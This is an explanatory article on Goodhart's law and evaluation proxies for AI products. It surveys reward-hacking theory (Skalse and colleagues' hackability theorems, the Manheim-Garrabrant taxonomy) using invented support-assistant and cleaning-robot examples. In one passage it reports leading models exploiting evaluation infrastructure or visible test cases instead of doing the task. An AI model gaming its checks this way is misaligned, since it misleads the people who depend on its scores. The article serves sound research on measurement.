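# The Goodhart test for evaluation proxies: judging whether a measure can improve without improving what users care about

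## What an evaluation proxy is and what the test asks

An evaluation proxy is an easily obtained measure that a team uses in place of the outcome, which is the behaviour or result that users care about. Companies that build AI products use proxies every day to guide their work. They run each new version of a system on a set of cases, or watch it with live users, and summarise what they see as a number, such as the share of software tests that its code passes, the grade that another AI model gives its answers, the share of its suggestions that users accept, or the count of thumbs-up clicks. People who use a coding tool, for example, want software that works and that a colleague can still maintain next year. A team cannot observe that on the day of a release, but it can run a test suite in minutes.

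The Goodhart test is the question of whether such a measure could improve without the outcome improving. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's observation about what happens to statistics once people use them to guide decisions. "Goodhart test" is a working name, not an established technical term. Researchers study the same question under other names, including reward hacking, overoptimisation and specification gaming. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe the common problem as a divergence between proxy and target under optimisation pressure.

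Teams have good reasons to use proxies. OpenAI wants its models to give helpful and accurate answers, but a person has to check each answer carefully to find out whether it is accurate. The company therefore trains a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, and then trains its models to score well on those predictions. Teams also choose proxies for convenience. Manheim (2023) observes in *Building less-flawed metrics* that people tend to use whatever data are readily available, although what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. For example, counting the lines of code that a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code performs.

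Optimisation pressure is how strongly a team selects or trains a system for a high score. A manager who checks a dashboard once a month applies hardly any, and releasing the better-scoring of two versions applies a little. Drawing 64 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling, with n = 64) applies more, and a long training run against the score can apply more still. OpenAI measures this pressure by KL divergence, which is how far the optimised system's distribution of outputs has moved from the original distribution. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a simpler model, in which a "regulator", meaning whoever is in charge, has a goal G that it cannot act on directly and a proxy M that it can. The regulator keeps only the states of the system in which M is at least some threshold c, so a higher c means more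 pressure.

### The support assistant

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, with a button that hands the conversation to a human. The outcome the company cares about is the share of problems solved, which it can measure only by phoning customers a week later. As a proxy, it uses the share of conversations that close without a human. Then a new version moves the button to a submenu, where many customers never find it.

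| Per 1,000 conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 600 | 700 |
| Solved among these | 360 | 385 |
| Handed to a human | 400 | 300 |
| Solved among these | 340 | 255 |
| Score (the proxy) | 60% | 70% |
| Problems solved (the outcome) | 70% | 64% |

The score rises by ten points while the share of problems solved falls by six. The whole difference comes from 100 customers who would have pressed the button but now cannot find it. Human staff would have solved 85 of their problems, while the assistant solves 25. If the company released only versions that score 65% or more, it would release the worse version and hold back the better one.

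For this test, gaming is any change that raises the proxy without raising the outcome, whatever the intention behind it. The designer may simply have wanted a tidier screen. The score also contained errors before anyone changed the button. Of the 600 conversations that the old version closed by itself, 240 were false passes, which count as successes by the proxy but failures by the outcome measure. The new version has 315 false passes. There are also errors in the other direction, because every problem that a human solves after a handover lowers the assistant's score.

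### Goodhart's sentence and the popular one

In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy) whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had targeted. Goodhart describes this in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

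The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (2009), a paper on audit in British universities that was first printed in 1997. Keith Hoskin had published a very similar line in 1996, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the social scientist Donald Campbell arguably preceded them all. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort the process behind it. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, which quotes both Goodhart and Strathern, explains that people change their behaviour in response to a measure, whether they set the target or have to meet it.

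For evaluation work, Goodhart's own wording is more useful than the popular version because it concerns a relationship between two quantities. In the support example, that relationship fails: the 70% still correctly measures closed conversations, but it is no longer a guide to solved problems. Goodhart also wrote "will tend to", which allows for exceptions that do exist but that the popular version rules out. *On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) builds on formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it harms the goal. Which case a team faces depends on how its proxy diverges from the outcome.

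### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimisation. They describe four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. In the simplest model, M = G + ε, where ε is normally distributed random noise. Choosing the highest M favors high ε as well as high G, so the winner's G is, on average, lower than its M suggests. For the support assistant, the best-scoring of twenty versions was partly lucky in which customers wrote in that week. If this luck varies as much as the real differences between versions, and those differences are also normally distributed, the team should expect about half of the winner's lead over the average to vanish when it measures again.

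*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because a team that knows the size of the noise can discount for it with Bayes' rule. The version with the highest score is then still the best bet. But this depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normal. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous values of G, and M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. A logging fault that marks every silent chat as closed would be an error of that size, and it would put the faulty version at the top of the company's ranking.

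Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Among versions of the assistant that close 55% to 65% of conversations, those that close more may well solve more problems, but a version that closes 95% must be failing to hand over customers whose refunds only a human can approve. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. A simple formula may fit the ordinary range well because the terms it omits are small there, but those terms grow large outside that range. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply and data from the ordinary range give little warning.

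Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. In the company's old data, closed conversations were correlated with solved problems because good answers produced both. Hiding the button increases closures without improving the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call the plainest case metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who alters grades, which does not improve what students learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study, gives an example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers of no higher quality. This would not count as causal under Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition, because they classify selection on a misunderstood correlation, without an intervention, as regressional or extremal. The four categories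 are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. For example, a vendor paid for each conversation its assistant closes could make the assistant end chats before the customer can object. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse a related case, in which a prediction formula is trained on honest data and people later alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, to get a better prediction. If that cost grows with the square of the alteration, people alter each input in proportion to its weight in the formula, so the most heavily weighted inputs are manipulated most. The formula then multiplies each alteration by the same weight, which makes the resulting bias proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

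The second party can also be the AI system. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and it cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger models. By 2026, Ulurmak and Kurban could cite a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on leading models that exploited the evaluation infrastructure or visible test cases instead of completing the task. They treat these as examples from particular set-ups, which show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

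A rising score and a falling outcome do not show which mechanism is at work, so Ulurmak and Kurban insist that each category requires evidence of the corresponding mechanism. The hidden button is a causal case if the company moved it and an adversarial one if the vendor moved it to collect more fees, yet the numbers in the table would be identical. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks right historically, since Goodhart's account concerns changed behaviour, not noise. Still, a broad list does little harm to a team looking for weak points in a proxy. The remedies also differ, since a second measurement exposes luck but a team can find a hidden button only by asking how a change raised the score.

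### Connection and gaming

The Goodhart test has two parts. The first is to judge connection, or how reliably the proxy moves when the outcome moves. The second is to judge gaming, or whether the proxy can rise without the outcome improving.

The support score is partly connected to the share of problems solved. If the assistant gives better answers and fewer customers need a human, both go up. If the company instead trains its human staff to solve 95% of the 400 conversations they receive under the old version, up from 85%, the share of problems solved rises from 70% to 74% but the score stays at 60%. If the assistant learns to pass difficult billing disputes to a human straight away, customers benefit but the score drops. The hidden button example already showed that the score can be gamed.

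The test needs both halves. If the company gave every version a score of 60%, whatever the version did, nobody could game the score, but it would carry no information about the product. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change raises it and lowers the true objective, and points out that a constant reward is unhackable whatever objective it is paired with. Being impossible to game is therefore no reason to recommend a measure unless somebody has also shown that the measure responds to something.

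The opposite failure is easier to miss. Suppose the company counted the share of customers who do not write again within a week. People whose problems are solved have little reason to write again, so the measure would rise with most real improvements and its connection to solved problems would look strong. But it would also rise if the company made its contact form hard to find. Past data cannot rule out this kind of gaming, because they cover only the versions the company has already built, and gaming could come from a change nobody has made yet. Closures and solved problems could have risen together for years before anyone changed the button.

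### The order of work

The test has five steps, and each depends on the ones before it. For example, without a stated outcome there is nothing to compare the score with, and a score that does not reflect real improvement is not worth stress-testing.

1. State the outcome in terms that somebody could check, such as "a week later the customer no longer has the problem", and list the ways to raise the score without it.
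2. Measure the connection by collecting the score and the outcome for the same conversations and the same versions.
3. Apply pressure. Select or train for the score harder than usual and see whether the outcome keeps up.
4. Audit the check itself, meaning the procedure that produces the score, for ways to earn a success without doing the work. In the support example any conversation that a customer abandons in frustration earns one.
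5. Decide on use. The closure rate might serve well enough as a figure on a weekly dashboard and still be unfit as a condition for release or a target for training.

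## What Skalse and colleagues proved about proxies

The support company might have avoided its mistake with a better proxy. Skalse and colleagues studied whether a proxy can guarantee that no change raises the score while hurting the outcome. They focused on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. If the system may behave in any way at all, a proxy provides this guarantee only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the outcome does or gives every behaviour the same score. If the system must choose from a short list of behaviours, more proxies qualify.

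### Definitions

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward function gives points for each action in each situation. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. J₁ is the value under the true reward function, which represents the outcome, and J₂ is the value under the proxy. For a product team, π is any version of the system it could build, J₁(π) is how well that version serves users on average, and J₂(π) is its average score. Each definition applies to a particular set of policies, Π, and a proxy can be hackable on one set and unhackable on another.

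| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable | Some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the outcome | Some π and π′ in Π have J₂(π) < J₂(π′) and J₁(π) > J₁(π′) |
| Unhackable | No change of policy does this | Π contains no such pair |
| Equivalent | The proxy and the outcome rank all policies identically | J₂(π) < J₂(π′) exactly when J₁(π) < J₁(π′) |
| Trivial | All policies have the same value | J(π) = J(π′) for every pair |
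| Simplification | The proxy ties some policies with unequal outcomes, but never reverses their order or separates policies of equal outcome | J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′); J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′); and some pair has equal J₂ but unequal J₁ |

Hackability is symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the outcome doesn't change whether the pair is hackable, but simplification works in only one direction. A pass/fail result can simplify a percentage grade because it merges many grades into two, but the reverse isn't possible because percentages separate students who all passed.

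### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers in brackets are the rewards for cleaning each room, in that order, and the robot's total is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The owner might mention only the attic and the bedroom, which gives the proxy [1, 1, 0], or only the attic, which gives [1, 0, 0].

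| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under [1, 1, 0], policies that score 0 have a true value of 0 or 1, those that score 1 have a true value of 1 or 2, and those that score 2 have a true value of 2 or 3. A higher score never comes with a lower true value, so the proxy is unhackable. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

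A proxy can also include every room but weight them all equally. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], which counts the rooms cleaned. The most valuable single room is worth 2 and the least valuable pair is worth 2.5, so a higher count always means a higher true value. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy fails. A robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises its count from 1 to 2, while the true value falls from 3 to 2.5.

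The paper's rule of thumb, drawn from these examples, is that a proxy can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail it includes. This works if the included rooms all count equally, but it is not reliable in general. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 0.8] and the proxy is [1, 1.5, 0], the omitted kitchen matters less than either of the other rooms. Yet the attic and kitchen together are worth 1.8, more than the bedroom's 1.5, while the proxy values them at only 1. The rule fails here because the kitchen's value of 0.8 is larger than the 0.5 difference between the other two rooms. According to an appendix to the paper, there is no obvious simple rule for safe omissions, and one has to compare sets of rooms directly. The number of pairs of policies to compare grows from 28 with three rooms to about 550 billion with twenty.

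In the same example, the proxy [1, 0, 0] is unhackable relative to [1, 1, 0], and [1, 1, 0] is unhackable relative to the true reward, but [1, 0, 0] is hackable relative to the true reward. So even if a team finds no reversals between an AI judge and its human graders, and none between the graders and the outcome, there may still be reversals between the judge and the outcome.

### Why the Goodhart test is stricter

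An unhackable proxy cannot rise while the outcome falls, but it can rise while the outcome stays flat. Under [1, 1, 0], a robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic gains a point without benefiting its owner. Under the Goodhart test, this is gaming. Skalse and colleagues do not discuss this test, but their definitions yield an exact condition for passing it.

To rule out gaming, every rise in the proxy must come with a rise in the outcome:

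J₂(π) < J₂(π′) implies J₁(π) < J₁(π′).

Equivalently, a policy whose outcome is no better must not have a higher score:

J₁(π′) ≤ J₁(π) implies J₂(π′) ≤ J₂(π).

If every proxy gain is an outcome gain, a policy π′ with a worse outcome than π can't have a higher score, which is the no-reversal condition in the definition of simplification. If the two outcomes are equal, neither score can be higher, so the scores must be equal, which is the other condition. The proxy is therefore a simplification if it ties any policies with unequal outcomes, and equivalent to the outcome otherwise. The same steps work backwards, so every proxy gain is an outcome gain exactly when the proxy is equivalent to the outcome or a simplification of it.

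The room count passes when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], because all eight policies then have different true values, so there are no equal outcomes to separate. When the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0] fails, as does every other proxy that adds up points per room, unless it gives each room the same number. A proxy that gives no points for anything also passes, as a trivial simplification.

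If a team spends a month on a change that raises the score but leaves users no better or worse off, it has lost a month of work and will probably report the change as progress.

### Theorem 1 and the effect of chance

So far the robot has always done the same thing, but many AI systems behave partly at random. A chatbot, for example, can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. Switching to this policy from always cleaning the kitchen raises the average score on the proxy [1, 1, 0] from 0 to 0.5, but lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.5. The proxy was unhackable across the eight fixed policies, but adding this random one makes it hackable.

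Theorem 1 generalises this. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on the set are also equivalent on it. An open set is one in which any policy's action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, as do the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that almost always choose the same action in the same situation. Ignoring bad or very erratic policies therefore does not avoid the problem.

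The theorem holds because value is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action in that state and adding up the results gives the policy's value:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R is the reward and F the visit count for action a in state s. If a system flips a coin at the start and then follows one of two policies throughout, its visit counts are the average of theirs, and so is its value under any reward function.

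This gives a short proof for policies that can make such a choice at the start and stick to it:

1. Suppose the proxy and the outcome are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best on both measures, and some policy is worst on both.
2. Mix these two, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both values rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum, so the mixtures work like the marks on a ruler.
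3. Any other policy has the same outcome as the mixture at some mark α and the same score as the mixture at some mark β.
4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than the policy on one measure and worse on the other. That is a reversal, which contradicts step 1.
5. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two measures rank all policies identically.

For the robot and the proxy [1, 1, 0], the best policy cleans everything and the worst cleans nothing. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 1 of a possible 3 on the true reward, so α is 1/3, and 0 of a possible 2 on the proxy, so β is 0. A robot that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6, halfway between α and β, and otherwise cleans nothing scores higher than the kitchen policy on the proxy (0.33 against 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1).

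The proof needs a further step for policies that look only at the current state. A robot that picks left or right once will reach one end of a hallway, while a robot that picks again at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues handle this case geometrically, in the space of visit counts, where all points with equal value lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for the proxy and the outcome cross, there is a wedge between them where one value is higher and the other lower, and an open set always contains policies inside that wedge. The surfaces must therefore coincide. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the directions in which small adjustments to the action probabilities raise each value fastest. Unless the two directions agree, some adjustment raises one value and lowers the other. If they agree throughout the region, the two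 rankings are identical.

A simplified measure can still be one that rises only when the original does. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* (Skalse, 2025) gives an example using two functions common in machine learning. ReLU is 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, while tanh is an S-shaped curve that always rises. ReLU ignores differences between negative numbers, but whenever it rises, tanh rises too. Once a team averages over many cases, as almost every evaluation does, the average ReLU value can rise while the average tanh value falls.

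A pass rate, for example, can rise while average quality falls. Suppose experts grade each of the support assistant's answers from 0 to 10, and the proxy is the share of answers graded 6 or higher. For any single answer, a better grade never turns a pass into a fail. But if one version's answers get a 10 half the time and a 5 otherwise, and another version's answers all get a 6, replacing the first version with the second raises the pass rate from 50% to 100% and lowers the average grade from 7.5 to 6. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy. If users care only about getting an answer that is good enough, the pass rate measures what they care about and the problem disappears, so the team has to decide whether its goal is good enough answers or a higher average grade.

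### Theorems 2 and 3: choosing from a short list

A team deciding what to release usually compares a handful of versions, and the results for finite sets like this are more encouraging. According to Theorem 2, every outcome has a proxy that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the outcome. One way to find it is to start with a proxy identical to the outcome and gradually change it into its exact opposite. Some pair of policies must swap places along the way, and the two are tied at the moment they swap. At the first such tie, the proxy has not reversed any pair, but it no longer ranks every pair as the outcome does.

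Theorem 2 originally required only that two policies in the set have different visit counts. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, every difference in value is a multiple of the same number, so the first tie makes all the policies equal and the proxy trivial. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line. If two versions have different outcomes, a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them the wrong way round or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The 2026 paper describes the correction as minor, which is fair for longer lists, but it matters when a team is choosing between two versions, the simplest release decision.

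Theorem 3 gives the condition under which a non-trivial simplification exists, and so when a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the outcome can pass the Goodhart test. Ties in the outcome can rule one out, because a simplification has to keep all of them. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and let t be the number of independent directions that lead from one policy to another with the same outcome. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when t ≤ d − 2, because keeping the ties uses up t of the d directions, the outcome uses one more, and at least one must be left for a different proxy.

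The published formula measures visit counts from zero instead of from each other, which makes the total one too high. It therefore wrongly implies that a non-trivial simplification exists for any two policies with unequal outcomes. Counting differences, as above, removes the error. The count also works for the robot with rooms in place of visit counts, so d is 3. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], there are no ties, so t is 0 and a simplification exists, namely the room count. If the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the robot can swap the attic for the bedroom or the bedroom for the kitchen without changing the outcome, so t is 2. In that case, no non-trivial simplification exists among proxies that add up points per room.

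Skalse doubts that the results for finite sets will help much in practice, because the proxies they guarantee are essentially the true reward with a small alteration. To confirm that a proxy is unhackable on a list of versions, a team also needs to know how the outcome ranks them, and once it knows that, it no longer needs the proxy to choose between them. Mixing versions can easily break the guarantee, as in the coin-flipping robot example, and a company does this whenever it sends 30% of its customers to one version and 70% to another.

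A training run can produce infinitely many versions of a neural network, but a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent every policy, so these versions may not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues only partly account for such cases, which fall between a short list of policies and the set of all policies. Suppose policy A has the best outcome, B the next best and C the worst, and the proxy ties B and C below A. Adding every mixture of B and C creates no reversal, because the proxy ties all of them. Adding mixtures of A and C does, because a policy that is mostly C with a little of A scores higher than B on the proxy but has a worse outcome. Theorem 1 therefore gives good reason to expect reversals in a trained system, but it does not prove that they occur in any particular network.

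### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it is small and unlikely to be encountered. Their example of a harmless reversal is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. That behaviour would have a good outcome but a low proxy score, and nobody would expect training to produce it. They worry more about simple behaviours with a good outcome and a low score. A system may learn these early in training, while the score and the outcome are still rising together, and the team may come to trust the proxy before further training makes the outcome worse.

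The coin-flipping robot is also a mild case, because maximising the proxy would not produce it. The highest possible score under [1, 1, 0] is 2, and every policy that achieves it cleans at least two rooms. Skalse and colleagues still count lower-scoring policies because training often stops well short of the best policy and sometimes jumps suddenly to a different kind of behaviour, so they make no assumption about which policies it will visit. This is their reply to the possible objection that Theorem 1 rules out proxies because of comparisons that never matter. It justifies the definition as a guarantee, but it does not show that a typical hackable proxy causes much damage.

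Knowing how large a reversal can be is often more useful than knowing whether one exists. For the robot, the true value is the score under [1, 1, 0] plus the value of the kitchen, which can fall by at most 1. When the score rises, the true value must fall by less than 1, if it falls at all, even if the robot acts at random. Similarly, if the outcome equals the proxy plus a neglected remainder in the same units, any loss when the proxy rises is smaller than the largest possible fall in the remainder. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true values differ by less than a chosen tolerance. For its own problem of inaccurate simulations, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a reversal only if both measures disagree by more than the tolerance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw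 and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when maximising a proxy that correlates with the outcome leaves the outcome worse than it was under a starting policy.

Hackability is a property of two measures and a set of policies, so a team can establish it before training anything. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes another common sense of "reward hacking", in which a trained model behaves badly while scoring well on the reward used to train it. A team has to look at what the model does to find out whether that has happened. In experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

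Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care. Later reports of leading models exploiting their tests make that harder to say, but the practical advice has lasted better. Skalse and colleagues consider learned reward models almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. For a product team, this means using the score to find promising versions and measuring the outcome before releasing one. Validating with the same score would add nothing, because a version that games the score will pass again.

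Skalse and colleagues also suggest restricting which policies the system can adopt, or optimising less hard. Quantilization, for example, optimises less hard by picking at random from the top few per cent of policies instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the conference version of the paper, they compare this with simplification, because both ignore differences among the best policies. Simplification can also ignore differences among policies in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking.

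### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Theorem 1 shows that harmful changes exist, but not that an optimiser will make them. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim to show that it will. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift their effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones.

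In the model, the outcome is a weighted sum of N qualities, where wᵢ is how much quality i matters. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N, and gives each covered quality a reward weight rᵢ. The system divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities, and extra effort on any one of them brings diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation, as opposed to the true outcome, drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if quality i had the weight

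- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Qualities that the evaluation doesn't measure lose weight relative to those it does, so they receive less effort than they should, and the outcome is worse than the best achievable.

In an invented example, the support assistant has two qualities, the accuracy of its answers and how easily customers can reach a human. Each has a weight of 1 in total quality, but the score counts only accuracy, also with a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and there are 100 units of effort to divide. An even split gives the highest total quality, 14.1. With λ = 0.5, the system spends 80 units on accuracy and 20 on access to a human, and total quality falls to 13.4. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99 and 1, and total quality falls to 10.9. The score rises each time because accuracy improves.

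The benchmark in the model is always the ideal outcome, not what users had before. If the company had started with 50 units of effort, divided equally, total quality would have been 10. Moving to 100 units with λ = 0.5 raises it to 13.4, so users gain even though the evaluation distorts how the system spends its effort. "Equilibrium" here means that an optimised system misses the best achievable outcome. This is much weaker than claiming that its outcome gets worse as its score improves.

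Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable, but their result needs more than the axioms. They require the evaluation to have fewer dimensions than the outcome. This alone causes no distortion, since a single score that weighted every quality exactly as users do would have one dimension and would steer the system perfectly. The distortion arises because they also assume that the score gives some qualities no weight. That is often realistic, but it does not follow from evaluation being finite, and a team can investigate whether it is true of a particular score. The proof also assumes that each quality needs its own separate effort. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a quality the score covers may improve others as well, and say that this weakens the distortion without eliminating it. But if a single kind of effort improved every quality, there would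 be no distortion, because the system would not have to divide its effort among them.

They also propose a distortion index, which divides a quality's weight in the system's behaviour by its true weight. They say that a covered quality gets too much effort exactly when its reward weight, rᵢ, is greater than its true weight, wᵢ. The support example contradicts this. If the reward weight for accuracy drops to 0.9, below its true weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, accuracy still receives 78 units instead of the ideal 50, because the only other quality has no reward weight. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities, not on whether it exceeds 1.

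Wang and Huang's most striking claim is that the number of qualities to check in an AI agent grows roughly with the square of the number of tools it uses, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 40 tools give 820. A team that writes five checks per tool would cover 91% of them in the first case and 24% in the second. This is plausible, although it counts a rare interaction between two obscure tools as much as any other quality. They also conclude that reward hacking grows without bound as coverage shrinks, but that does not follow from the model. The table extends the support example to a large number of equally important qualities and shows the loss in total quality compared with the ideal.

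| Share of qualities covered | Loss with λ = 0.5 | Loss with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 4% | 42% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 23% |

When the evaluation covers almost nothing, it can draw little effort away from everything else, and the weight the system still gives to the true outcome determines how it spends its effort. The loss is greatest at intermediate coverage, when the score covers enough to steer the system but leaves out much of what matters.

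The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also calls the exploitation of flawed proxies inevitable and attributes it to compressed objectives, unconstrained optimisation and static evaluation. A team has some control over all three, since it can score more qualities, limit how hard it trains against the score and update its checks.

Wang and Huang's procedure for assessing a system before deployment is still useful for finding weak points. A team lists the qualities that matter, estimates how much users value each one, then changes one quality at a time and watches how the score responds. If users value a quality but the score does not respond to it, the system can get worse on that quality without lowering its score.

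## Stating the outcome and listing ways to raise the score without it

Wang and Huang's procedure starts with a list of the qualities that users value, which a team can write only after deciding what the product should achieve. Most teams have a phrase such as "make developers more productive", but people can agree on that goal and still disagree about whether the product has improved. One engineer may think a new version of a coding tool is better because developers accept more of its suggestions, while another thinks it is worse because developers spend longer repairing the code.

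### Writing the outcome statement

A usable outcome statement names who should benefit, by when, and what evidence would settle a dispute. For the coding tool, it might read: "Developers with the tool switched on finish their tasks in fewer working hours, including hours they and their colleagues spend on review and on repairs in the following 30 days." The evidence could be time records for a random sample of tasks under each version and the repository's history of later repairs.

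If the statement covered only developers who accept suggestions, the average could improve because the developers the tool served worst had stopped using it. If it left out colleagues, a version that gave them twice as much code to review would seem to have no downside. The 30-day period is long enough for many bugs to surface but too short to reveal code that becomes hard to maintain after a year. A longer period would catch more of these problems but delay every decision. The team should write down what its statement leaves out, because the statement is itself a proxy in those respects.

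One way to check the outcome statement is to ask the new version's strongest supporter, before anyone sees the results, what finding would show that the new version had made things worse. If the supporter cannot name one, the statement needs more work.

### From the score to the outcome

The next job is to write out the steps that connect the score to the outcome. Acceptance rate, for example, is the share of a coding tool's suggestions that developers accept, usually by pressing a key. Its chain looks like this:

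1. The tool shows a suggestion.
2. The developer accepts it.
3. The code survives the developer's own editing.
4. The code passes review and works in use.
5. The developer finishes the task sooner, and nobody has to spend the saved time on repairs.

The acceptance rate covers only the first two steps. At each step, the team asks what else could produce the same change. Better suggestions raise the rate, but so do easier ones. Developers may accept a suggestion as a rough draft and then delete most of it. Code can remain in place because nobody looked at it closely, and code that works may still have taken a colleague an hour to review.

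The same few explanations come up for many products, so a team can reuse the following questions.

| Possible cause | Question | What to record beside the score |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Would the score rise if the system simply did more? | Results per user or per task |
| Selection of easy cases | Can the system skip, refuse or hand over hard cases, or can the mix of users change? | All cases that arrived, including skipped ones |
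| Length and style | Would the same content score higher if it were longer or more confident? | Scores for the same content in different forms |
| Timing | Does the team take the score before failures can appear? | A second measurement later |
| Shifted costs | Does somebody whom the score ignores have to do more work? | Time spent by reviewers, support staff or customers |
| Silence | Does the score count a missing response as a success? | Silent cases as a separate group, with a sample followed up |

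Answering "yes" does not prove that a particular gain is false. It tells the team which other number to look at before believing it.

### Acceptance rate for code completions

GitHub originally optimised its completion tool, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then realised that focusing heavily on this rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose one version shows 100 suggestions of 60 characters each and developers accept 30, while another shows 200 suggestions of 10 characters each and developers accept 100. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, but the amount of accepted code falls from 1,800 characters to 1,000.

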